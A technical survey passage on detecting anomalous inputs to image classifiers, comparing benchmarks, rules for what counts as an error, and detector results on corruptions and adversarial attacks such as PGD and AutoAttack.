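*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a standard test for detectors. It has four sets of normal images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ImageNet's 200-class subset, ImageNet-200. In its standard setting, every image that a detector should flag shows a new class. For ImageNet, these images come from five datasets. The classes in SSB-hard and NINCO resemble the known ones, while those in iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are less similar.

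OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting adds images of known classes that differ from the training data to the in-distribution test set. For ImageNet, these images come from ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs; ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as illustrations and sculptures; and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs. OpenOOD uses corrupted images only as in-distribution examples, so flagging one counts as an error. It contains no adversarial images.

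BROAD, the benchmark by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, puts corruptions and attacks in the same test. It uses ImageNet as the normal set and has twelve datasets of anomalies:

| Kind of shift | Datasets |
|---|---|
| New classes | iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O |
| Attacks | PGD, AutoAttack |
| Corruptions | defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow, brightness |
| Synthetic images | 25 images per class from each of two generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion |
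| Several labels | 2,000 photographs that each show at least two known classes |

BROAD has no geometric corruptions, and all four of its corruptions are at severity 5, so it can't be used to measure how well methods detect milder ones. All its attacks use the same L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Guille-Escuret and colleagues computed each attack once against a ResNet-50 and once against a vision transformer. They then tested both networks on both sets of images, so the tests for each network include white-box attacks and attacks transferred from the other.

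BROAD's white-box PGD attack reduced the transformer's accuracy to 0.4%, but the ResNet-50 still classified 39.3% of the attacked images correctly. The attack on the ResNet-50 was probably badly tuned, because Lorenz and colleagues reached a 99.97% success rate against a ResNet-50 with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255.

Lorenz and colleagues extended OpenOOD by attacking its normal images with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a masked version of PGD. FGSM and PGD had budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. Masked PGD changes one random patch, with no limit on how much the pixels change. On CIFAR the patch covers 8 by 8 pixels, a sixteenth of the image. PGD and DeepFool fooled the networks almost every time, while FGSM's success rate ranged from 59% on CIFAR-10 to 95% on ImageNet-200. The extension doesn't include corruptions, transferred attacks or attacks aimed at the detectors.

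### Three rules for a correct alarm

Under the broadest rule, shift detection, a detector should flag every image that comes from a different source than the training data. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that any shift can threaten safety, that a warning may be easier to produce than a right answer, and that a post-hoc detector doesn't affect accuracy on normal images. They also give cases where an alarm is useful even if the classifier isn't fooled. A security team can learn from a failed attack that somebody is trying, and a website may want to identify synthetic images whatever they show. Another argument is that engineers know a classifier's accuracy only on the kinds of image they have tested. If they haven't tested it on foggy images, they have little reason to trust its answers on them, even when those answers are right.

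Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for error detection instead. They say a detector should flag the images that the classifier gets wrong and accept all others, because its purpose is to stop wrong answers before they do harm. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and call the task out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike in shift detection, which images should be flagged depends on the classifier, since different networks make different mistakes.

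Their first argument is that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Any line between normal and shifted images along this scale is arbitrary, whereas whether the classifier got an image wrong is a definite fact.

Their other argument is that even a perfect shift detector is a poor error detector. Suppose it is given 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened by a factor of 2. At the accuracies above, the network makes 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened images. The perfect shift detector flags all the brightened images and none of the originals, so it catches 196 of 259 errors, or 76%, but also blocks 804 correct answers.

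Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector on 27 datasets of new classes, corruptions and attacks, with two networks each. Even for new classes, where every answer is wrong by definition, it typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the networks also made mistakes on normal images. It missed more in the tests with corruptions and attacks. The ranking of six real detectors also changed with the rule for what should be flagged, so doing well at detecting shifts is weak evidence that a detector will catch errors.

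Other work on safety monitoring takes this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, adopts error detection partly because classifiers misclassify some of their own training images. Guérin and colleagues found 127 such images among 50,000. When they left these out while fitting a simple detector, its average recall, the share of errors it caught, rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with no change in average precision. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, widens the model's scope to inputs on which its output is acceptably accurate.

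Error detection doesn't require defining a shift, but it still needs a correct label for every image. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of the pictures they brightened most is still a dog. Under this rule, the detector should also accept a lucky guess on a barely visible object, because the guess is correct.

Full-spectrum detection, a third position, flags only new classes and accepts known classes however the image looks. The argument for it is that a camera system has to work in fog, and flagging every foggy image would disable it just when people need it. A better classifier can learn to recognise a dog in fog, but no classifier can correctly label an animal missing from its list of classes. New classes also call for a different response, such as collecting examples and adding a label. The weakness of this approach is that it counts accepting a foggy image as correct even when the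 classifier has mislabelled it.

The table shows the three rules applied to five images. The classifier has classes for dogs and wolves but not zebras. The scores come from a hypothetical detector that is very sensitive to fog, and a high score indicates an anomaly.

| Image | Score | Shift detection | Error detection | Full-spectrum detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, labelled "dog" | 0.2 | accept | accept | accept |
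| Clear dog, labelled "wolf" | 0.3 | accept | flag | accept |
| Foggy dog, labelled "dog" | 0.7 | flag | accept | accept |
| Foggy dog, labelled "wolf" | 0.8 | flag | flag | accept |
| Zebra | 0.6 | flag | flag | flag |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector raises an alarm on the foggy dog that the classifier labelled correctly. In shift detection the alarm is correct. The image scores above both clear dogs, and the AUROC over all five images is a perfect 1. In error detection the alarm is false, and the foggy dog scores above two of the three images that the detector should flag, which lowers the AUROC to 0.67. In full-spectrum detection the alarms on both foggy dogs are false. The zebra scores above the two clear dogs but below the two foggy ones, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

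BROAD uses a less strict version of error detection. For corruptions, it compares corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong with clean images that it gets right. It leaves out corrupted images that the classifier gets right, such as a correctly classified photo of a dog in fog, so a detector isn't penalized for flagging them. Guérin and colleagues would count those flags as false alarms.

### Results when corrupted images count as normal

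Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, measured how much the rule matters on real images. They wanted new classes that looked like ImageNet in every other respect, so that a detector couldn't succeed by noticing a different camera or style. They started from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet comes from, and removed every class that contains or belongs to a known one. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand to avoid pairs that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violin and viola. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

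The next table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The new classes always come from ImageNet-OOD. In the last column, the detector should flag new classes and misclassified ImageNet-C images, and accept ImageNet-C images that the network classifies correctly.

| Score | Clean images normal, flag new classes | ImageNet-C normal, flag new classes | ImageNet-C, flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|
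| MSP | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.808 |
| MaxLogit | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.769 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.755 |
| ASH-B | 0.795 | 0.515 | 0.677 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.707 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.571 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.602 |
| KNN | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.519 |

The last two columns use the same kinds of image and the same detectors but differ in the rule for what should be flagged. MSP rises from little better than guessing to 0.808. Four of the eight scores fall below 0.5 when all corrupted images count as normal, which means they tend to rate a corrupted image of a known class as stranger than a clean image of a new class.

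In this table, MSP, the oldest score, is best at flagging errors. MaxLogit is slightly better than MSP at flagging new classes on clean images, but Yang and colleagues found that this lead comes from scoring misclassified ImageNet images as more normal, not from ranking the new classes as more anomalous. Scoring those images as more normal helps if all known classes count as normal, but hurts if the aim is to catch errors.

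Yang and colleagues concluded that recent detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. To check that this wasn't just because the altered images lay further from ImageNet, they compared ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD images at similar distances, measured with a separate network. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the ImageNet-R images better. They also showed the effect in a single photograph by zooming in on an ostrich. The network still recognised the bird with 98% confidence, and the photograph's MSP was higher than that of 95.3% of the new-class images. But its ViM score, which had been higher than 99% of theirs before the zoom, was higher than only 61.6% afterwards.

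They also ran seven detectors on five networks with random weights, which had not learned what normal images look like. The detectors still rated heavily blurred images as anomalous and noisy images as normal, while new classes scored near 0.5. Part of a detector's response to a corruption may therefore have little to do with what the classifier has learned.

One objection to the middle column is that the normal images are corrupted while the images of new classes are clean, which penalizes any detector that responds to corruption. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this imbalance. Its ImageNet-X benchmark splits the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones, with closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees is unknown. A second benchmark,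 ImageNet-FS-X, adds images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C to both the known and the unknown classes.

They tested nine detectors based on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. Adding the altered images lowered every detector's AUROC by 4 to 7 percentage points. Most of the added images are not corrupted, though, and on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, AUROC was more than 20 percentage points lower than on the original ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the detectors hardly changed between the two benchmarks, so the altered images made the task harder without favouring a different kind of detector.

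Guglielmo and Masana ran more than 20 post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the energy score's average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.84 in the standard setting. ReAct fell from 0.87 to 0.74, and their own method, RAS, from 0.87 to 0.70. ASH had the highest full-spectrum average, 0.76. Distance-based scores varied widely across datasets. ViM reached 0.93 on Textures but only 0.46 on SSB-hard, whose classes resemble the known ones. The full-spectrum averages combine corruptions with new styles and new photographs, so they don't isolate the effect of corruption.

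Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, do isolate it. They applied all 15 corruptions at severity 5 to images of both known and new classes, much as fog affects everything a camera sees. The detector has to flag only the new classes. The table shows some of their results for ImageNet with a RegNet, a convolutional network, averaged over five sets of new classes.

| Score | Clean | Corrupted |
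|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Energy | 0.855 | 0.762 |
| ODIN | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 |
| KNN | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| RMDS | 0.910 | 0.507 |

The scores that rely only on logits fell moderately, while those that compare an image with stored training activations collapsed. Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest that the stored information no longer matches the images once everything is corrupted. That explains a fall towards 0.5, but not an AUROC of 0.263, which requires corrupted images of known classes to lie further from the training images than corrupted images of new classes. The collapse did not occur with CIFAR-100 and a different network, where the distance-based KNN score fell from 0.812 to 0.654 but stayed ahead of MSP, which fell from 0.753 to 0.616.

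Their method, DART, replaces the stored training activations with two running averages of test images, one for images it classifies as known and one for the rest. It makes the first split using MSP, then scores each image by its relative distance to the two averages and updates them. An image at distance 2 from the "known" average and 6 from the other scores 6/(2 + 6), or 0.75. DART's AUROC was 0.961 on clean ImageNet images and 0.891 on corrupted ones. But it needs a stream of images with enough similar anomalies to form an average, and its AUROC dropped to 0.68 when the researchers mixed all five sets of new classes.

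### Where attacks fit

Adversarial images rarely come up in this dispute because a successful attack changes the image and makes the prediction wrong, so both shift detection and error detection should flag it. The two differ only on failed attacks. In the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, these are rare with PGD but common with FGSM on CIFAR-10.

Full-spectrum detection is harder to justify for attacks than for corruptions. An adversarially perturbed photo of a dog still shows a dog, so under the full-spectrum rule a detector should accept it, even though the attacker chose the perturbation to make the classifier fail. The argument that classifiers should handle altered images applies to attacks too, but until they do, accepting attacked images would defeat the detector's purpose. Full-spectrum benchmarks avoid the problem by leaving attacks out.

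The rule still affects any comparison between corruptions and attacks. A perfect error detector would give a score of 1 to every mistake and 0 to everything else. Suppose it were tested for shift detection on the CIFAR-10 network of Guérin and colleagues, which errs on 6.3% of the original images and 19.6% of those brightened by a factor of 2. Its AUROC would be only 0.57 on the brightened images, but 0.97 on an attack that always succeeds. The detector would seem much better suited to attacks, although it catches every error in both cases.

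## Experiments that test corruptions and attacks on the same detectors

Researchers can compare corruptions with attacks by keeping the classifier and detectors fixed and changing only the images. If one detector beats another on fog but loses to it on PGD, the reversal must come from the images. This design can't isolate which property of the images is responsible, because foggy and attacked images differ in the size of the change, its structure and how often the classifier gets them wrong. A result at one strength also doesn't show what happens at another. The AUROCs below are for shift detection unless stated otherwise.

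### Severe corruptions and strong attacks on ImageNet

Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 17 existing detection scores on BROAD in 2023, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It also has a class token, which combines information from the patches and is used to predict the image's class.

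The table shows some of their results. The corruption columns average over BROAD's four corruptions, and the attack columns average over its white-box and transferred PGD and AutoAttack images.

| Score | ResNet-50, corruptions | ResNet-50, attacks | Transformer, corruptions | Transformer, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.867 | 0.612 | 0.786 | 0.585 |
| Energy | 0.911 | 0.596 | 0.838 | 0.597 |
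| ODIN | 0.885 | 0.544 | 0.797 | 0.523 |
| ASH | 0.911 | 0.696 | 0.838 | 0.597 |
| ViM | 0.870 | 0.629 | 0.798 | 0.569 |
| MDS, first block | 0.765 | 0.550 | 0.315 | 0.677 |
| MDS, last layer | 0.752 | 0.689 | 0.833 | 0.748 |
| MDS, all layers | 0.894 | 0.715 | 0.956 | 0.856 |

Across the two networks, all 17 scores did better on the corruptions than on the attacks, except MDS on the transformer's first block. The ranking of the scores also depends on the network. ASH was well ahead of energy on attacks against the ResNet-50, but the two had practically identical results on the transformer, so ASH's pruning seems to have had no effect there.

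### White-box and transferred attacks

The attack averages combine very different results. The next table lists these results separately for the ResNet-50 and adds Gaussian noise for comparison. The network classified 74.2% of the unaltered images correctly.

| | Gaussian noise | White-box PGD | White-box AutoAttack | Transferred PGD | Transferred AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 5.7% | 2.2% | 25.8% | 68.1% | 43.2% |
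| MSP | 0.949 | 0.308 | 0.822 | 0.580 | 0.736 |
| Energy | 0.979 | 0.185 | 0.845 | 0.594 | 0.760 |
| ODIN | 0.990 | 0.129 | 0.797 | 0.550 | 0.702 |
| ViM | 0.971 | 0.394 | 0.829 | 0.543 | 0.751 |
| MDS, last layer | 0.964 | 0.882 | 0.744 | 0.468 | 0.663 |
| MDS, all layers | 0.995 | 0.860 | 0.811 | 0.468 | 0.721 |

Gaussian noise and white-box PGD caused about the same number of classifier errors, yet the energy detector scored 0.979 on the noise and 0.185 on the attack. ODIN's scores were even further apart, while MDS over all layers did well on both. The number of errors therefore can't explain why the confidence-based scores failed on PGD. Those scores were more normal for most attacked images than for unaltered photographs, as one would expect if the attack produced large logits for wrong classes.

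The transformer shows the same split. On white-box PGD, MSP scored 0.266 and energy 0.252, while MDS scored 0.785 whether it used the last layer or all layers.

The 2.2% accuracy on white-box PGD comes from the appendix of the BROAD paper, but the main text gives 39.3%. The lower figure is probably correct, because a weak attack would be unlikely to reduce the energy detector's score to 0.185.

The AutoAttack results are harder to trust. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, so with the same budget it should fool the classifier at least about as often as PGD. But it left 25.8% of the images correctly classified on the ResNet-50 and 50.7% on the transformer, where PGD left only 0.5%. For each image, Guille-Escuret and colleagues also kept the AutoAttack result with the most confident wrong prediction, which should have made detection by MSP harder. An MSP score of 0.822 is therefore surprising,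 and the stored images may be weaker than those a proper AutoAttack would produce.

Transferred PGD mostly failed as an attack, lowering the ResNet-50's accuracy by only about six points, and the scores in the table stayed between 0.46 and 0.60. MSP's attack average of 0.612 combines a score far below chance on white-box PGD, one near chance on transferred PGD and two fairly good scores on AutoAttack.

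### First layer, last layer and all layers

The three versions of MDS use the same formula on the same images, so they show how much the choice of layer matters. On the ResNet-50, the first block scored 0.983 on Gaussian noise but 0.464 on defocus blur. On the transformer, its first block scored 0.070 on snow, so it rated nearly every snowy image as more typical than a clear one. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used only the class token from the transformer, which after one block has probably gathered little information from the patches.

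Averaging the distances over all layers gave better results on corruptions than using either end of the network:

| Test | First block | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, blur | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.929 |
| ResNet-50, white-box PGD | 0.712 | 0.882 | 0.860 |
| Transformer, snow | 0.070 | 0.851 | 0.961 |
| Transformer, brightness | 0.154 | 0.686 | 0.863 |

The middle layers probably supply most of the improvement on corruptions. In the snow test, for example, the first block's scores run in the wrong direction and the last layer reaches only 0.851, so those two alone probably could not produce 0.961. On white-box PGD, however, the last layer alone does slightly better than the average.

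The all-layer version of MDS has serious weaknesses on other tasks. On photographs that show two known classes, its AUROC was 0.261 with the transformer and 0.300 with the ResNet-50, so it tends to rate them as more normal than ordinary photographs. It is also nearly useless for finding the classifier's mistakes on unaltered ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 0.549 on the transformer and 0.547 on the ResNet-50, compared with 0.892 and 0.863 for MSP. Replacing MSP with this detector would improve a system's warnings of altered images but lose most of its warnings of ordinary errors.

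### Combining several scores

Since different scores fail on different images, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them. They treated an image's detection scores as a list s and fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions, to the lists from normal images:

p(s) = Σₖ πₖ N(s; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each component k has a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ. The method treats an image as anomalous if its list of scores has low density under the mixture. The researchers fitted ten components to the correctly classified images from a held-out set of 45,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose the number of components by how well the mixture detected mistakes on normal images, so the method needs no examples of corruptions or attacks.

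The mixture can flag an image whose confidence is unusually high or unusually low. It can also flag an unusual combination of scores that are each ordinary. Suppose two scores each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images, with a correlation of 0.9. Under a single Gaussian, an image that scores 1.5 on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 2.4 from the mean. An image that scores 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other has a squared distance of 45, because the two scores almost never differ that much on normal images. An attacked image with high confidence and unusual activations could stand out for this reason.

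The researchers dropped scores that performed close to chance at finding errors on normal images, and avoided highly correlated pairs. They built one set of eight scores for each network and a faster set of five: MSP, MaxLogit, energy, MDS on the last layer, and MDS on all layers.

On the transformer, the eight-score ensemble reached 0.928 on corruptions and 0.827 on attacks. MDS over all layers scored higher on both, but only 0.261 on images with several labels, where the ensemble scored 0.733. The ensemble averaged 0.844 over BROAD's five kinds of shift, compared with 0.776 for the best single score.

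The gain was smaller on the ResNet-50. The ensemble averaged 0.739, about two points more than SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. Guille-Escuret and colleagues state a gain of 4.04 points, but that is the lead over ReAct, which has a lower average than both SHE and ASH in their table.

The ensemble worked on white-box PGD, where the confidence-based scores failed. It reached 0.892 on the ResNet-50, although several of the eight scores it combines were below 0.5 individually. The five-score version reached only 0.669, but it is faster. It adds 19% to 25% to the classifier's running time, while an eight-score version can take as long as 14 runs of the classifier. BROAD's attacks target the classifier rather than the ensemble, so these results don't show how well the ensemble would detect attacks designed to evade it.

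### Detecting shifts, errors or attacks alone

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested the same scores as detectors of classification errors. For attacks, they compared images that the classifier got right with attacked versions of the same images that it got wrong. They found that the methods' relative performance was very consistent between the two tasks, and suggested that engineers may not need to sacrifice one aim for the other.

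Their results support this better for attacks than for corruptions. On the ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the two orderings of the 17 scores is about 0.88 for attacks and 0.67 for corruptions, where 1 means an identical order. On corruptions, MSP rises from 14th in shift detection to 5th in error detection, while MDS over all layers falls from 7th to 14th. The test is also lenient. Guérin and colleagues used a stricter one and found that rankings did change.

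Other detectors are meant to react to attacks and ignore corruptions. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes one and tests it on CIFAR images with Gaussian noise to check that it does not flag them. The detector reaches 96.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99. The noisy images count as harmless in this test, so a high AUROC means the detector tends to ignore them, whereas in shift detection it would mean the detector tends to flag them.

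### Rank reversals with milder changes

BROAD's severe corruptions are easy to detect. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) instead averages results over all severities of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the standard 15 and four extra. It tests a ResNet-18 with ten attack settings, covering FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at several budgets. Its detector, also called TASTE, combines the classifier's gradient with a separate image-generating model and is designed to respond to changes that the classifier is sensitive to. The last column shows results on five datasets with other content, such as house numbers and scenes.

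| Score | Corruptions | Attacks | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Energy | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| ASH | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| ReAct | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| KNN | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| ViM | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| TASTE | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Of the ten detectors in the study, Energy ranked first on corruptions and ninth on attacks, while ReAct ranked last on corruptions and second on attacks. Picking the top detector for corruptions would therefore have been a poor choice for attacks. Mahalanobis distance had mediocre, nearly equal scores on both.

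The corruption scores differ little, and none of these detectors would be useful as an alarm, because even the lowest FPR95 was 0.87 on corruptions and 0.84 on attacks. Every detector scored lower on CIFAR-10-P, which includes rotations and translations, than on CIFAR-10-C, but by less than 0.04.

MSP scored 0.61 on these corruptions and 0.867 on BROAD's. The mild severities in the CIFAR-10-C average probably explain much of the difference, but the studies also used different networks and image sizes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of severity.

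Kozyra and Reinert's ImageNet experiment has no corruptions. It compares attacks with the same five datasets, enlarged to ImageNet's resolution:

| Score | Attacks | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Energy | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| ReAct | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| ViM | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| KNN | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| SCOPED | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| TASTE, extended | 0.77 | 0.85 |

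The detectors again ranked differently on attacks than on the other datasets. ViM was best on the other datasets but scored well below 0.5 on attacks. SCOPED, a detector built on an image-generating model, was best on attacks but slightly worse than guessing on the other datasets. ReAct, which ranked second on attacks with CIFAR-10, scored only 0.31 on attacks here, so a detector that does well on attacks against one network may do poorly on attacks against another.

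Kozyra and Reinert conclude that no method dominates. Their extended version of TASTE has the best overall average on ImageNet, 0.799 against 0.761 for Mahalanobis distance, but this average gives equal weight to each of ten attacks and only five other datasets. Weighting the two groups equally would give averages of 0.811 and 0.802, so most of the lead comes from the choice of test sets.

### A detector tuned on new classes

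Mondal and colleagues tested whether detector settings chosen on images of new classes also work on corruptions and attacks. They used PLF, a shaping method that they derived from their information-theoretic account and first presented in 2025. PLF passes each activation in the penultimate layer through a function made of three straight segments, with a possible jump after the first, and then computes the energy score. Depending on its seven settings, PLF can suppress small activations, as ASH does, or flatten large ones, as ReAct does.

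A search procedure tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that best separated ImageNet photographs from 1,763 images of new classes. The 2026 extension of the paper then tested the tuned detector, without further adjustment, on ImageNet-C and on the attacks in BROAD. The classifier was a ResNet-50.

| Score | ImageNet-C | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLF | 0.847 | 0.867 | 0.621 |
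| Energy | 0.825 | 0.850 | 0.575 |
| ReAct | 0.823 | 0.846 | 0.592 |
| MSP | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.625 |
| ViM | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.627 |
| KNN | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.649 |
| MDS | 0.691 | 0.682 | 0.636 |
| Gram matrices | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.588 |

The tuning carried over to some extent, since PLF beat plain energy by 2 to 5 points on all three tests even though the search had used neither corrupted nor attacked images. But KNN, which needs no such search, did slightly better than PLF on ImageNet-C and beat it by more on PGD. Gram matrices ranked first on corruptions and second to last on PGD.

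The PGD scores are too close together to show much about which detector handles attacks best. They also look more like BROAD's results for transferred PGD than for white-box PGD. Energy scored 0.575 here, compared with 0.594 on transferred and 0.185 on white-box PGD in BROAD. Many of the PGD images used here may therefore not have fooled the classifier. Most scores on AutoAttack are close to those on ImageNet-C, which adds to the doubt about BROAD's AutoAttack images. When Kozyra and Reinert generated their own AutoAttack images, MSP scored far below 0.5 on the stronger ones.

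### Reconstructions and agreement between layers

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of the same detector on both corruptions and attacks. It used capsule networks, whose units output vectors instead of single numbers. The vector for each class describes how an object of that class appears in the image. A second network, trained along with the classifier, reconstructs the input from the predicted class's vector alone. If the prediction is wrong, the reconstruction should differ from the input. The detector flags an image if its Euclidean distance from the reconstruction exceeds a threshold, which is set so that 95% of normal validation images pass.

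The experiments tested the detector on MNIST handwritten digits, using standard attacks and Corrupted MNIST, a set of altered digits that people can still read. The attacks were white-box and untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. The results give the share of images that were both misclassified and not flagged, so they measure error detection. The table shows results for the capsule network.

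| Change | Misclassified | Misclassified and not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 19% |
| Contrast | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Fog | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Rotation | 6.5% | 2.2% |

The detector caught all the errors from PGD and from fog, so one detector can do well on both an attack and a corruption. Its misses came from subtler changes of both kinds. Blur left only 4.1% of images misclassified and unflagged, and rotation 2.2%, but these were about 40% and a third of the errors that those corruptions caused. Qin and colleagues also built two detectors on ordinary convolutional networks. These caught PGD just as well, so a test with PGD alone would not have distinguished them from the capsule network. On the contrast corruption, however, they left 32.6% and 49.4% of images misclassified and unflagged, compared with none for the capsule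 network.

The detector performed much worse against an attacker who knew about it. Qin and colleagues modified PGD to alternate between steps that raise the classification loss and steps that make the redrawn image match the input. The share of successful, unflagged attacks on the capsule network rose from 0% to 37.9% on MNIST, and was 97.5% on photographs of house numbers. They also expected the method to have difficulty on ImageNet, where two pictures of the same thing can be far apart in Euclidean distance and the network would have to redraw the whole background from a class vector.

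Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, keep the idea of checking the predicted class against other evidence but don't redraw the image. Their detector, MACS, works on a finished classifier in four steps:

1. It compresses the input to each chosen layer into a short vector, keeping the directions that affect the layer's output most.
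2. It groups these vectors into clusters, using a Gaussian mixture fitted to training images.
3. It estimates from the clusters how likely each class is, which gives one set of class probabilities per layer.
4. It compares this map of probabilities with the typical map for the class that the network predicts.

Suppose the network labels an attacked photo of a dog as "truck", but its earlier layers still produce patterns typical of dogs. The map then differs from the one for trucks, even if the final logit for "truck" is very large. Capelli and colleagues report that their method detects errors, distribution shifts and attacks better than leading methods, based on tests with VGG16 (an older convolutional network) and a vision transformer.

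### Results on more than one classifier

Most of these comparisons use one or two trained networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differ in training, for instance in how the training images were altered or whether they included attacks. Many detectors did worse on networks with other training recipes than on conventionally trained ones. Detectors that use more of the network's internal representations held up better. A network's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well detectors worked on it. A reversal in detector rankings on a single ResNet-50 may therefore be partly due to how that network was trained.

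*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses a design that avoids some of these limits. It covers 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, all 19 corruptions at five severities, and PGD at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, so both the network and the strength of the change vary. The detector alters the image in several ways and checks whether the classifier's answer and confidence stay the same. On four of the classifiers, the study adds an attacker who knows this and looks for an image that maximises

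L(x′) = CE(z(x′), y) − λ · (1/K) Σₖ [ CE(z(Tₖx′), ŷ(x′)) + |c(Tₖx′) − c(x′)| ]

Here CE is the cross-entropy, z the logits, y the correct label, ŷ the predicted label, c the confidence and Tₖ the k-th of the detector's K alterations to the image. The first term rewards a wrong prediction. The second, with weight λ, penalises any change in the predicted label or confidence under these alterations. Ordinary PGD optimises only the first term, and corruptions are not optimised for either.

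## Experiments by type and severity of corruption

An average over many corruptions can hide large differences between them. On CIFAR-10, ODIN's AUROC averages 0.55 over all corruptions, but it is 0.80 on contrast and 0.44 on Gaussian noise. The table shows more of Kozyra and Reinert's results for individual corruptions. Rotation and translation come from CIFAR-10-P and the rest from CIFAR-10-C. All AUROCs are for shift detection.

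| Corruption | MSP | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Snow | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Contrast | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Translation | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Defocus blur | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
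| Frosted-glass blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Impulse noise | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

### Results for each family

Fog and snow are both weather, but they affect detectors differently, so a shared everyday cause is a poor guide to how a detector will respond. ODIN is the best of the five detectors on fog and the worst on snow, where it does slightly worse than chance. Mahalanobis distance does a little better on snow than on fog. Fog covers the image in a smooth haze that weakens the differences between neighbouring pixels, while snow adds small bright marks.

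The two photometric changes, contrast and brightness, differ even more. Lowering the contrast pulls all pixel values towards their average and flattens the edges that a network relies on. Brightening raises the values together and leaves most edges in place. Every detector does better on contrast than on brightness, where none scores above 0.55. A low score on brightness isn't always a fault, because under error detection, flagging a brighter image that the classifier still gets right counts as a false alarm.

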